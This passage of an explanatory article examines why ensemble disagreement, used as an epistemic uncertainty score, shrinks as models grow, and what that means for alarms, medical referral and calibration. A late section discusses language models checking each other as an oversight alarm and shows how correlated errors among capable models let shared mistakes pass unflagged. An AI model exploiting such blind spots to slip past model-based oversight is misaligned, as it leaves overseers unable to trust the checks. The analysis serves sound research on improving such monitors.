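Both columns use the same data and model, and every member fits the training set perfectly. Only the starting weights determine whether a larger model appears more or less uncertain. Real networks do not gain independent new features as they widen, so the table illustrates the mechanism but does not predict their behavior.

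Weight decay can also erase the starting function. In the linear model, a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights shrinks the part of the weights outside the span of the data by a factor of e^(−λt) over a training time t, because the data don't constrain that part. Once λt reaches 1, only about 14 percent of its variance remains. Long training with weight decay would therefore remove this kind of disagreement in networks of any size. Weight decay cannot fully explain why disagreement falls with width, though, because Fellaji and colleagues also found the fall without it.

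### Random features

Dern and colleagues study random-feature models, which lie between the linear model and a real network because only their output weights train. They show that an infinite ensemble of these models equals a single infinitely wide one, which implies that sufficiently wide members all agree. This result differs from that of Lee and colleagues because Dern and colleagues study the smallest weights that fit the data, which gradient descent finds when the output weights start at zero. Their models therefore have no starting function to preserve, and all the disagreement comes from the random features.

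The theorem assumes that training puts no penalty on the weights. It also assumes that the features don't have very heavy tails, and that they vary enough for any set of them as large as the training set to fit arbitrary labels. Rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input, fail the last condition, but arbitrarily close approximations to them satisfy it. With a small penalty, the gap between the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model grows at most in proportion to the penalty. With fewer features than examples, the two are no longer equivalent, and averaging many models acts like a penalty on large weights.

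Earlier work usually assumed that the features follow a bell curve. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) use a version of that assumption to derive the error formulas in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*. They also note that, as the number of features goes to infinity, all ensemble members with a given penalty learn the same function. A penalised model of this kind has only one best setting of the weights, so their starting values don't affect the result.

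The variance between members, which in Dern and colleagues' models measures the effect of added capacity, has a simple form when the features follow a bell curve:

Var(f(x)) = r²(x) × S / (D − N − 1).

Here D is the number of features, N is the number of training examples, and S measures how large a function is needed to fit the labels. The factor r²(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty at x. The ensemble's disagreement therefore ranks inputs exactly as the Bayesian model would. In this setting, widening the members by increasing D shrinks their disagreement towards zero but leaves r²(x) unchanged. The AUROC of an ideal, very large ensemble would not change either, because it depends only on the ranking.

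Initializing the output weights randomly at the usual scale prevents the collapse. By the same reasoning as in Young's theorem, this adds r²(x) × (1 − N/D) to the variance. The next table gives the variance from both formulas for six training examples with S = 6, in units of the Bayesian variance r²(x).

| Features (D) | Output weights start at zero | Output weights start at random |
|---|---|---|
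| 10 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 1.16 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

In the last column, the variance falls with size and stops at the Bayesian value. This agrees with Lee and colleagues and He and colleagues, who both state that an infinitely wide network is an exact sample from a Gaussian process posterior when only its last layer trains, from a random start. A fall in disagreement can therefore move the estimate closer to the Bayesian answer or further from it, depending on how the last layer starts.

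The exact ranking depends on the bell-curve assumption. Dern and colleagues found that with rectified units, six training points and 200 features, the ensemble variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process variance across the input range. They conclude that the ensemble variance then can't be interpreted as uncertainty in the conventional sense, and they urge caution about using it where safety is at stake.

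### When every member learns the same hedge

In the linear model, disagreement persists because many solutions fit equally well. Young's other theorem covers the case where only one forecast is best. It assumes that the networks can represent that forecast and that, with enough training, every run gets close to it. The disagreement score then goes to zero for any number of networks, whatever the true epistemic uncertainty. So does any other measure that varies smoothly with the predictions and is zero when they match.

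Young's test case for this theorem is the noisy hidden switch, which sets the probability of an outcome to either 0.9 or 0.1. Each training task has a new switch setting, and the network's only input is 12 coin flips that carry no information about the setting, so the best forecast is always 0.5.

The score fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats between training steps 10 and 30,000, while the true value was 0.368. By then, the members' probabilities typically differed from their average by only about 1.3 percentage points. In an ensemble that represented the true uncertainty, half the members would predict 0.9 and half would predict 0.1. But each of those members would have a higher expected loss than one that predicts 0.5, so training removes the differences that would have made the score correct. The early value of 0.231 wasn't a sound estimate either, because it reflected the random starting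 weights.

All these networks had 32 hidden units, so the fall comes from training, not size. Increasing the size could also reduce disagreement, because larger networks can represent the best forecast more closely, so the errors of separate runs can differ less.

Whether this collapse is a mistake depends on what the score should measure. By Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' definition, a network that predicts 0.5 has no avoidable loss, because 0.5 is the true probability given the 12 coin flips. The 0.368 nats then count as irreducible, and a score near zero is correct. Young counts them as epistemic because someone who knew the switch setting would not have that uncertainty. Young's definition is the useful one for a doctor deciding whether to order another test, since a different kind of observation would remove the uncertainty.

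### Trained deep networks

The linear approximation works surprisingly well even far from its ideal conditions. Lee and colleagues trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all of CIFAR-10, using squared error, and its outputs on individual images closely followed those of the linear version. The match worsened with more data and improved with more width. The approximation can also fail late in training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, because some raw class scores keep growing. As those scores grow, a starting function of fixed size may matter less, which would lower the disagreement score in a way the squared-error formulas do not capture.

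The equivalence between ensembles and wide models also holds approximately for ordinary networks. Dern and colleagues trained such networks on 12,000 records of California house prices and compared large ensembles with a single large network. The predictions differed substantially when the networks had too few parameters to fit the data. The difference shrank once they were overparameterised, though the change was less sharp than with random features.

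The 1/width rate is the least secure of these results. Bordelon and Pehlevan derived it at the level of rigour usual in theoretical physics, without a formal proof. Their leading-order formula also breaks down when the number of training examples approaches the width, and most real datasets have far more examples than that. According to *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, wide networks agree closely throughout training on simple image tasks, but on ImageNet and language modelling they increasingly depart from the infinite-width behaviour as training goes on. Disagreement between language models falls much more slowly with size than a 1/width rate would imply, which is consistent with this finding.

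## Should epistemic uncertainty grow with model size at all?

Epistemic uncertainty should not always grow with model size. A larger model allows more rival explanations of the same data, which is a reason for its uncertainty to grow, but it can also learn things that a smaller model cannot represent, which is a reason for its uncertainty to fall. Fellaji and colleagues regard falling uncertainty scores as a paradox because they consider only the first effect.

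### Two principles

Fellaji and colleagues set two requirements for any measure of epistemic uncertainty. Under their data-related principle, the measured uncertainty at an input must never rise when the training set gains examples. Under their model-related principle, it must never fall when the model becomes more expressive, because more functions then fit the data and the posterior spreads over all of them.

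We can compare two models' expressiveness by checking whether one is a submodel of the other. Model A is a submodel of model B if freezing some of B's parameters turns B into A and the remaining parameters have the same prior in both. A narrow network is a submodel of a wide one, since setting the extra units' weights to zero gives the narrow network.

Their main example is Bayesian linear regression, which predicts a weighted sum of k known functions of the input, called regressors. If each weight has prior variance s₀², the noise has variance s² and there are N examples, the epistemic variance of a prediction is

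U = k / (1/s₀² + N/s²).

When there are 1,000 examples and both variances equal 1, U rises from 0.010 with 10 regressors to 0.100 with 100 regressors. Adding examples lowers U, so both principles hold.

The formula assumes a known noise level, uncorrelated regressors of equal scale and independent normal priors. It also assumes many more examples than regressors, so that the data constrain every weight about equally. Overparameterised networks have more weights than examples. With 2,000 regressors and 1,000 examples, at least 1,000 independent combinations of the weights would keep their full prior variance. The average uncertainty would then be at least 1,000, whereas the formula gives about 2. Uncertainty would still rise with size, but the formula could not be used to estimate by how much.

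Whether epistemic uncertainty grows or shrinks with model size also depends on the prior. The table uses the same formula with 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, but the prior variance of each weight shrinks as the model grows.

| Regressors (k) | Prior variance 1 | Prior variance 1/k | Prior variance 1/k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 30 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.009 |

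The uncertainty in the last column rises and then falls. The definition of a submodel excludes this case, because a weight that both models share must have the same prior in both. But the usual random starting weights of a neural network also shrink as the network widens. If they act as the prior, a narrow network is not a submodel of a wide one, so the model-related principle does not apply. The principle does apply if weight decay acts as the prior, with the same strength at every width.

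### Exceptions under exact inference

Neither principle holds in every case, even for a perfect Bayesian. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, and gives the remaining 1 percent to the possibility that it lands heads 10 percent of the time. Two tails in a row should lower the person's confidence in the first possibility from 99 to 55 percent, which raises the mutual information from 0.017 to 0.365 nats.

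Fellaji and colleagues acknowledge such cases and prove that the data-related principle holds on average over the new examples the model expects to see. That average can stay the same, as in Young's hidden switch, where more of the same data does not change the uncertainty. Researchers still use the principle to check new methods. For example, *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) reports how a classifier's measured uncertainty changes as its CIFAR-10 training set grows.

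The general argument for the model-related principle is weaker, as Fellaji and colleagues admit. They show that a large model has at least as much epistemic uncertainty as the average of its submodels, weighted by how plausible each is given the data. But a designer wants to compare the large model with one particular submodel, which may be very implausible given the data.

A larger model can also have less epistemic uncertainty than a smaller one. Suppose that in a small model every training outcome is a fair coin flip, and the chance of heads at a new input is equally likely to be 90 or 10 percent. A larger model has one extra parameter, which can switch on a rule that all training outcomes are heads and the chance of heads at the new input is 90 percent. The switch is equally likely to be on or off at first. After ten heads in a row, the rule is 1,024 times as plausible as coin flips,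 and the larger model's epistemic uncertainty at the new input is about 0.0009 nats. The small model's uncertainty is still 0.368 nats, because in that model the run is luck and gives no evidence about the new input.

The small model is a submodel of the larger one by the definition above. The small model's uncertainty is greater because it cannot represent the pattern in the data.

### Error that a small model cannot see

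The linear model also shows that epistemic variance can be low because relevant regressors are missing. Suppose the outcome depends on 100 regressors, whose true weights have a variance of 1. A model with only ten of them has an epistemic variance of 0.010, but the 90 missing regressors alone give it an average squared error of about 90. The model with all 100 has ten times the epistemic variance, 0.100, but its average squared error is only about 0.1.

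Whether the ten-regressor model's error counts as epistemic uncertainty depends partly on how the term is defined. Fellaji and colleagues reserve it for variation in the estimate due to limited data, and treat a model's lack of expressiveness as a separate problem. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, include both. They divide epistemic uncertainty into the distance between the truth and the best model of the chosen kind, the systematic bias of training, and the variation due to the data and to the training procedure. A larger model can reduce that distance while increasing the variation, so the total can rise or fall.

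The wider definition is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to trust a prediction, because a doctor relying on the prediction is no safer when the error comes from a missing regressor than when it comes from a small sample.

Some experiments suggest that disagreement responds to capacity more than to data. Dern and colleagues cite work by Abe and others in which an ensemble's variance correlated strongly with the improvement expected from a larger model. If disagreement is high where extra capacity would help, it should fall once the model has that capacity. This prediction is the opposite of the model-related principle and fits the experiments on width better.

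### Weights that leave the prediction unchanged

A model with more parameters has more to be uncertain about, which is the intuition behind the model-related principle. In neural networks, much of that extra uncertainty has no effect on predictions. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) derives this for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged.

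For a positive input x, a unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 contributes 3 × 2x = 6x to the output. A wider network can replace it with two units, one with weights 1.2 and 1.8 and the other with weights 1.6 and 2.4. They contribute 2.16x and 3.84x, which add up to 6x. The squared weights sum to 13 in both networks, so weight decay penalizes them equally. In general, the output and the penalty stay the same if each copy has both original weights multiplied by √c, where the values of c for the copies are positive and sum to one. Because every such division gives the same output, no amount of data can determine how the contribution is divided.

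Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable. Rügamer shows that the posterior over the weights can stay spread out even when the data fully determine the function and the variance of the predictions goes to zero. In simulations, Rügamer fitted networks with five to 40 hidden units to between 64 and 16,384 examples generated by a network with five. The sampled weights divided the contributions among surplus units much as the theory predicted.

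Linear regression with uncorrelated regressors has no such redundancy, so counting parameters works there. Adding an exact copy of each of the ten regressors in the earlier example doubles the number of weights to 20, but the epistemic variance stays at 0.010 because the copies cannot produce any new function. The k in the formula is therefore the number of distinct ways the prediction can vary, not the number of weights.

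Rügamer also calls the leftover uncertainty about weights epistemic. It matters for methods that work directly on the weights, but it does not affect the disagreement score, which depends only on predictions. The result removes one argument for expecting the score to grow. It does not show that the score should shrink, because it describes the limit of unlimited data. With limited data, some of the extra weights may well allow new functions that the examples do not rule out.

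### How much of the uncertainty an ensemble captures

A frequentist treats the true parameters as fixed and asks how much the result would vary if someone repeated the whole procedure, including data collection. Jain and Bates take this approach in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They give the training examples random weights, train a network on the reweighted data, and repeat. They prove that, under standard statistical assumptions, the mutual information computed from these networks approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows.

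Jain and Bates then divide that estimate into a part from randomness in training and a part from the data, much as Neal and colleagues divided the variance. By the chain rule, the two parts add up exactly to the estimate. To measure them, Jain and Bates trained 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted datasets for most tasks, and ten networks on each of ten reweighted datasets for ImageNet.

| Task | Data part as a fraction of training part | Implied share from training randomness | Deep ensemble's score as a fraction of training part |
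|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.11 | 90% | 0.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.30 | 77% | 0.92 |
| AG News articles | 0.37 | 73% | 0.88 |
| ISIC skin lesions | 0.66 | 60% | 0.84 |

An ordinary deep ensemble therefore measures the training part quite accurately but misses the data part. Ranking inputs by the ensemble's uncertainty gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the training part, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. The data part was largest for the skin lesions, which had only 900 training images and where overlooking uncertainty could do the most harm.

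The proportions depend somewhat on the method. The CIFAR-10 figure rose from 0.11 to 0.24 when Jain and Bates used ordinary resampling, which leaves out some examples entirely, and to 0.21 when they cut the dataset to 5 percent of its size. Training randomness was the larger part in every test.

Neal and colleagues found the opposite in wide, simple networks, where the variance between datasets was larger than the variance between runs. They used fresh training sets instead of reweighted ones and measured variance instead of mutual information, so the results are not directly comparable. Width could also explain the difference if ensembles capture most of the uncertainty at ordinary widths but less of it in wider networks. Jain and Bates did not vary network size, so repeating their experiment at several widths would test this.

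The theorem also requires that the model can represent the truth and that the data can identify its parameters. Rügamer shows that large networks violate the second condition, so the link to the Bayesian value is least secure in the models where the collapse occurs.

Still, the division helps explain a fall in the score. Randomness in training is a real source of error for anyone who uses a single network. When width removes it, the network becomes more dependable without any new data, so that part of the fall reflects a real improvement. But if width removed all of this randomness from the skin-lesion classifier and left the data part unchanged, the ensemble's score would be zero even though 40 percent of the original epistemic uncertainty remained.

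### Better calibration with less disagreement

Larger models are sometimes better calibrated even when the disagreement score fails to measure their uncertainty. This can happen because calibration depends on how well predictions match outcomes, while the score is calculated only by comparing predictions with each other.

Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 80 percent of the time. Two small networks give "yes" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.75, so they disagree and neither is calibrated. Two larger networks both give 0.80, so they agree and are perfectly calibrated. They may still be missing information that would make the answer clearer, just as a language model can be calibrated while ignoring its context.

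Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both quantities in the Pythia language models. The last column of the table shows how much a flexible correction to a single model's probabilities could reduce its loss, which is a lower bound on the model's calibration error. All figures are in nats per byte.

| Parameters | Average loss | Spread between models | Loss recovered by recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
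| 14 million | 0.915 | 0.0471 | 0.0014 |
| 31 million | 0.823 | 0.0435 | 0.0011 |
| 70 million | 0.755 | 0.0422 | 0.0013 |
| 162 million | 0.658 | 0.0344 | 0.0012 |
| 405 million | 0.588 | 0.0297 | 0.0004 |

The largest of these models had the lowest loss, the least disagreement and the smallest correctable error. The improvement in calibration may not continue, since the recoverable loss rose from about 0.0002 at 2.8 billion parameters to 0.0004 at 12 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, but nearly all of that drop came by 14 billion parameters.

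Calibration can also improve while a model's stated confidence stays the same. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) examines models that express their confidence in words or numbers. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size, and larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards that nearly constant level. For example, if a model's stated confidence is always 90 percent, an increase in accuracy from 50 to 85 percent reduces its calibration gap from 40 points to 5, but users still cannot tell right answers from wrong ones by the stated confidence.

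Other measurements show no general benefit from size. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, judged language models on the meaning of their answers and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error in the settings where their theory predicts good calibration. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies text that models generate themselves, where small errors accumulate from word to word. Calibration error on this text shrank so slowly that cutting it tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data.

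In small image classifiers, extra size can worsen calibration. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.013 for a network with 22,000 parameters and 42 percent accuracy, and 0.110 for one with 1.2 million parameters and 72 percent accuracy. The smaller network's confidence was low on nearly every image, in line with its low accuracy.

Averages also mix easy inputs with hard ones. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares three models only on exam questions where their predictions agreed, so all three had the same accuracy, 54 percent. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, got worse with each increase in size. Selecting questions on which all the models agree favours very easy and very hard ones, and three models are too few to establish a trend. But the selected questions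 include the cases in which agreement misleads, since the models gave the same wrong answer to 656 of them. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) reports that in several families of language models, miscalibration varied more from one kind of input to another as the models grew. Good calibration on average therefore does not show that a low disagreement score is reliable for a particular group of inputs.

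### Comparing the score with the error

Lower measured epistemic uncertainty in a larger model is justified only to the extent that the model also makes less avoidable error on the inputs that matter. Avoidable error excludes noise in the data, which would remain however good the model was. Increasing disagreement between models for its own sake would be a poor substitute for making uncertainty track this error. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a penalty that pushed language models apart, disagreement grew at every model size, but mostly because the individual models had become worse.

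The Pythia models pass this test on ordinary web text. Between 14 million and 405 million parameters, their spread fell by 37 percent and their avoidable loss fell by 56 percent, assuming an irreducible loss of 0.334 nats per byte. Passing means only that the spread falls no faster than the avoidable loss. The spread can still be far too low at every size, as it is here.

The drop in the epistemic uncertainty score is harder to justify for Kirsch's image classifiers. On handwritten digits, the score fell much further than the error rate as the networks got wider. Some of the remaining errors may be on digits that nobody could read, so the avoidable error may have fallen further than the error rate did. This doesn't justify the drop on pictures of clothing, where the score fell by half even though no digit label is correct for a shirt and the wider networks had seen no more clothing than the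 narrow ones.

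## What happens to systems that use the score as an alarm?

An alarm based on the disagreement score can stop sounding when a larger model replaces a smaller one, because the scores shrink while the threshold stays the same. This can happen even if the larger model is better at telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Resetting the threshold fixes the problem unless the score ranks inputs in the wrong order. Some experiments have found wrong rankings, but they are not a general result of size.

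The system uses the alarm to decide, case by case, whether to rely on a prediction. If the score is above the threshold, the system declines to answer, calls a person or takes a safe action, such as slowing a car. High average accuracy cannot replace this check, because accurate models still make individual mistakes that are obvious on inspection, as Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*. Lowering the threshold catches more of these mistakes but also sends more correct predictions to review.

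### A threshold that no longer fits

A fixed threshold can stop working even as the ranking improves, as happened with the MNIST networks that Kirsch trained at different widths. The table compares the networks' scores on handwritten digits with their scores on out-of-distribution pictures of clothing.

| Width | AUROC, disagreement score | AUROC, total uncertainty | Mean disagreement score on clothing minus mean on digits |
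|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.824 | 0.833 | 0.188 |
| ×2 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.194 |
| ×4 | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.169 |
| ×8 | 0.842 | 0.847 | 0.144 |
| ×32 | 0.847 | 0.851 | 0.099 |
| ×128 | 0.848 | 0.851 | 0.100 |

Suppose an operator sets the alarm at 0.15. In the narrowest networks, this threshold lies between the mean scores for digits (0.040) and clothing (0.228). In the widest networks, the mean score for clothing is 0.110, below the threshold. Individual scores vary, so some clothing inputs would still set off the alarm in the widest networks, but the means do not show how many.

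Clothing stands out more relative to digits in the wide networks. Its mean score is about 6 times the mean for digits at the smallest width and about 12 times at the largest. An operator can use this by setting the threshold at a percentile, such as the score that 5 percent of ordinary inputs exceed, and recalculating it for each new model. If a new model halved every score, the recalculated threshold would halve too, and the alarm would sound for the same inputs.

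Setting the alarm threshold at a percentile of the scores on ordinary inputs fixes the rate of false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the alarm catches enough out-of-distribution inputs. AUROC doesn't guarantee this either, because it averages over all thresholds and an alarm uses only one. Suppose 80 percent of out-of-distribution inputs score above every ordinary input and the rest score below every ordinary input. The AUROC is 0.8, and an alarm with 5 percent false alarms catches 80 percent of the out-of-distribution inputs. Now suppose every out-of-distribution input scores above exactly 80 percent of the ordinary ones. The AUROC is still 0.8, but the same alarm catches none of them, because its threshold is higher than 95 percent of the ordinary scores.

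Total uncertainty ranked the MNIST and clothing images slightly better than the disagreement score at every width, even though the disagreement score is supposed to detect unfamiliar inputs better because it leaves out ambiguity in the data. A system that switched to total uncertainty would still need its threshold reset, because the gap in total uncertainty between clothing and digits also shrank with width.

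### A ranking that fails

Fellaji and Pennerath found that the ranking itself can fail. They tested whether the disagreement score of their simple networks could separate CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. For large networks trained on few images, the conditions in which the epistemic uncertainty hole appears, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the score was typically higher for a CIFAR-10 photograph than for a house number.

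The AUROC also fell below 0.5 for small networks trained on many images, and Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation. Detection worked well for large networks trained on many images, which is the combination most like real use. On MNIST, the mean score was higher on clothing than on digits at every size they tried, although the gap narrowed as the ensemble members got larger.

An operator could not fix the reversed ranking by flagging low scores instead of high ones, because the order depends on both the size of the network and the amount of data. A system that starts with a small dataset could switch from one order to the other as it grows. Detecting the switch requires measuring the AUROC again whenever the network or the training set changes substantially.

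Christensen and colleagues found that larger EfficientNets were better at detecting image classes withheld from training, even though their disagreement scores fell. Kirsch, by contrast, thinks the decline in AUROC among groups of CIFAR-10 networks is large enough to remove the score's advantage over simpler measures, such as a network's confidence. But much of that decline could come from having fewer groups, so it does not show that larger networks rank inputs worse.

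The score can also misrank inputs in networks of any size, because it counts disagreement that doesn't affect the decision. Suppose two members both give class A a probability of 0.9, but one gives the remaining 0.1 to class B and the other gives it to class C. Their disagreement score is 0.069 nats. Two members that predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) favour different classes, but their score is less than a third as high.

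Gillis and colleagues therefore propose a score for deciding whether to trust a prediction. It compares the gap between the two leading classes' average probabilities with how much the members vary on those classes. When the members favour different classes, as in this example, the average probabilities are equal, so there is no gap and the prediction correctly looks unreliable. Collapse would still affect this score, because when members converge, the variation between them shrinks and the prediction looks more reliable, whether or not they are right.

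### Referral in medicine

A study of thyroid scans shows how much a suitable threshold can vary. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of five networks on a collection of 5,000 ultrasound images. The system refers an image to a radiologist if the disagreement score is above a threshold or the estimated probability of cancer is intermediate. Otherwise, it recommends a biopsy if the probability is high and suggests no biopsy if it is low. The study used stored images, so the system did not affect anyone's treatment.

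Sadib and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the images for testing. They set the threshold so that 80 percent of a separate tuning set would pass. The thresholds ranged from 0.0065 to 0.0111, and the share of test images referred to a radiologist ranged from 22.9 to 39.3 percent. Retraining the same network design on a somewhat different selection of images changed the appropriate threshold by up to 70 percent, so retraining is a reason to reset it even when the model size stays the same.

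The next test used 614 images from another dataset, with every threshold fixed in advance. The AUROC for telling malignant from benign nodules fell from 0.94 to 0.79, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.014 to 0.190. The system referred 83.7 percent of the images to a radiologist, compared with an average of 31.1 percent on the original collection.

Those two referral rates are not directly comparable because the outside test used a stricter threshold. Only about half of the tuning images would pass it, so the system would have referred at least about half of the original images at that setting. Some referrals also came from intermediate probabilities rather than disagreement. Still, the system as a whole became more cautious on unfamiliar images, the opposite of the feared effect of collapse, but it left the radiologist with most of the work.

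The disagreement score was also the weakest of the three measures that Sadib and colleagues compared for ranking errors. They averaged the error rate among accepted images as the system accepted more images, starting with the least uncertain. This average was 0.045 with the disagreement score, 0.036 with the variance between members and 0.031 with the ensemble's plain confidence. This is probably because many errors occur on ambiguous images, where all the members give similar, hesitant predictions. Disagreement is low on such images, but confidence is low too.

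The choice of measure mattered less in the full referral system, because the system already sent images with intermediate probabilities for review. It suggested no biopsy for 0.39 percent of malignant images when using the disagreement score, compared with 0.14 percent when using plain confidence. These are about 14 and 5 images out of 3,574, too few to establish a difference.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) confirms that abstention becomes less reliable as conditions change. It compares real classifiers with an ideal one that always rejects its own errors first. The real classifiers fell further short of this ideal as the data moved away from the training data, in tests that included cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data. Rescaling a single network's confidence improved its calibration but not its choice of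 which cases to reject. Deep ensembles improved that choice because pooling several networks can change how the cases rank by confidence.

These studies do not show whether larger networks make abstention safer or riskier under such changes, because they were not designed to vary network size. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that few studies test abstention on shifted data, and that most of those test new classes rather than familiar classes under new conditions. A scan from a different machine is an example of the latter. Abstention tests for driving and robotics that cover several network sizes and realistic shifts also appear to be missing. Such tests would need to count the harm from false alarms too, since a car that brakes without cause is also dangerous.

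### When language models check each other

Disagreement between different language models can also serve as an alarm. One model produces or judges an answer, another checks it, and a person steps in if the two differ. The models often come from different companies, so they are not a deep ensemble, and width alone cannot explain any growth in their agreement. But this alarm also fails when both models make the same mistake.

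More accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent, though that baseline is probably too low because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The link between accuracy and shared mistakes is harder to dismiss, because it remained after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the models had the same developer.

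*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models after correcting for accuracy. The correction matters because two accurate models agree often even if their errors are independent. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of them. Agreement beyond the level expected from accuracy alone rose with capability. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so the trend does not seem to come from capable models failing only on the hardest questions.

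A growing overlap does not mean that two capable models are jointly wrong more often. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this standard formula to study pairs of models that accept the same false claim. When both models have the same error rate p, it follows that disagreement exposes a share (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of each model's errors. Improving the models lowers p, which raises this share, but the share still falls if ρ rises enough.

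*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports accuracy and error correlations for language models asked to judge which of two responses was better. Five small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were right 66 percent of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.20. Three frontier models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, averaged 92 percent, with a correlation of 0.56. Pairs with one frontier and one open-weight model had a correlation of 0.07. The next table applies the formula to these averages.

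| Pair of judges | Both wrong | Cases where they disagree | Share of the first judge's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and open-weight | 16.0% | 35.9% | 53% |
| Frontier and frontier | 4.8% | 6.5% | 40% |
| Frontier and open-weight | 3.6% | 34.8% | 55% |

Two frontier judges are jointly wrong much less often than two open-weight judges. But when a frontier judge is wrong, a second one is less likely to disagree with it, so comparing their answers catches a smaller share of the errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found the reverse trend in language models trained from different random seeds, where disagreement accounted for a growing share of the avoidable loss. Their models were trained on the same task and measured by their next-token probabilities, so both findings can be true.

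Pairing a frontier judge with a weaker one exposes more of the frontier judge's errors, but a person would have to check every disagreement. The two disagree in about a third of all cases, mostly because the weaker judge is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that a mixed group of 11 judges provided more independent evidence than the frontier judges alone. The mixed group's majority vote was still less accurate, at 91.5 percent compared with 93.3 percent for the three frontier models from different companies.

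Choosing models from different families may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. They found that accuracy mattered more than the choice of family. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

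*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. When an unlikely event happens, even perfect forecasters will all have given it a low probability, so some of the correlation reflects aleatoric uncertainty rather than a shared lack of knowledge.

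Large groups of models call for similar caution. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3 percent. No vote among the models could have produced a right answer to those 17 problems, but the models may have given different wrong answers, so disagreement might still have raised an alarm. A mistake in the answer key or automatic grading would also make every model appear to fail a problem.

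The trend also has exceptions, since highly capable models don't always make the same mistakes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares ten models on 62 questions. The deviations of one cluster of models had an average correlation of 0.90, but those of Claude and Gemini, the pair with the best scores, had a correlation of only 0.12.

A second model can also be useful without giving an answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and measured how low a probability a second model assigned to that answer. On a broad exam, this measure detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's entropy. It worked even when the second model was no more capable than the first. On questions that required retrieving a fact, the first model's uncertainty sometimes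 detected errors better. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The benefit may be smaller for frontier models, because evidence suggests that stronger models share more errors.

Logical contradictions can reveal some of the errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If two models both accept both claims, they share at least one error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. The check misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Classifiers trained on both claims of each pair often erred in this way, so fewer contradictions don't necessarily mean fewer shared errors.

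### Replacing the model

No one appears to have traced an accident to epistemic uncertainty collapse. Kirsch warns that underestimated uncertainty could compromise decisions in safety-critical systems but does not cite a case. Such an accident would be hard to recognise because the system's records would contain only a low uncertainty score and an accepted prediction, as they do when the system works properly.

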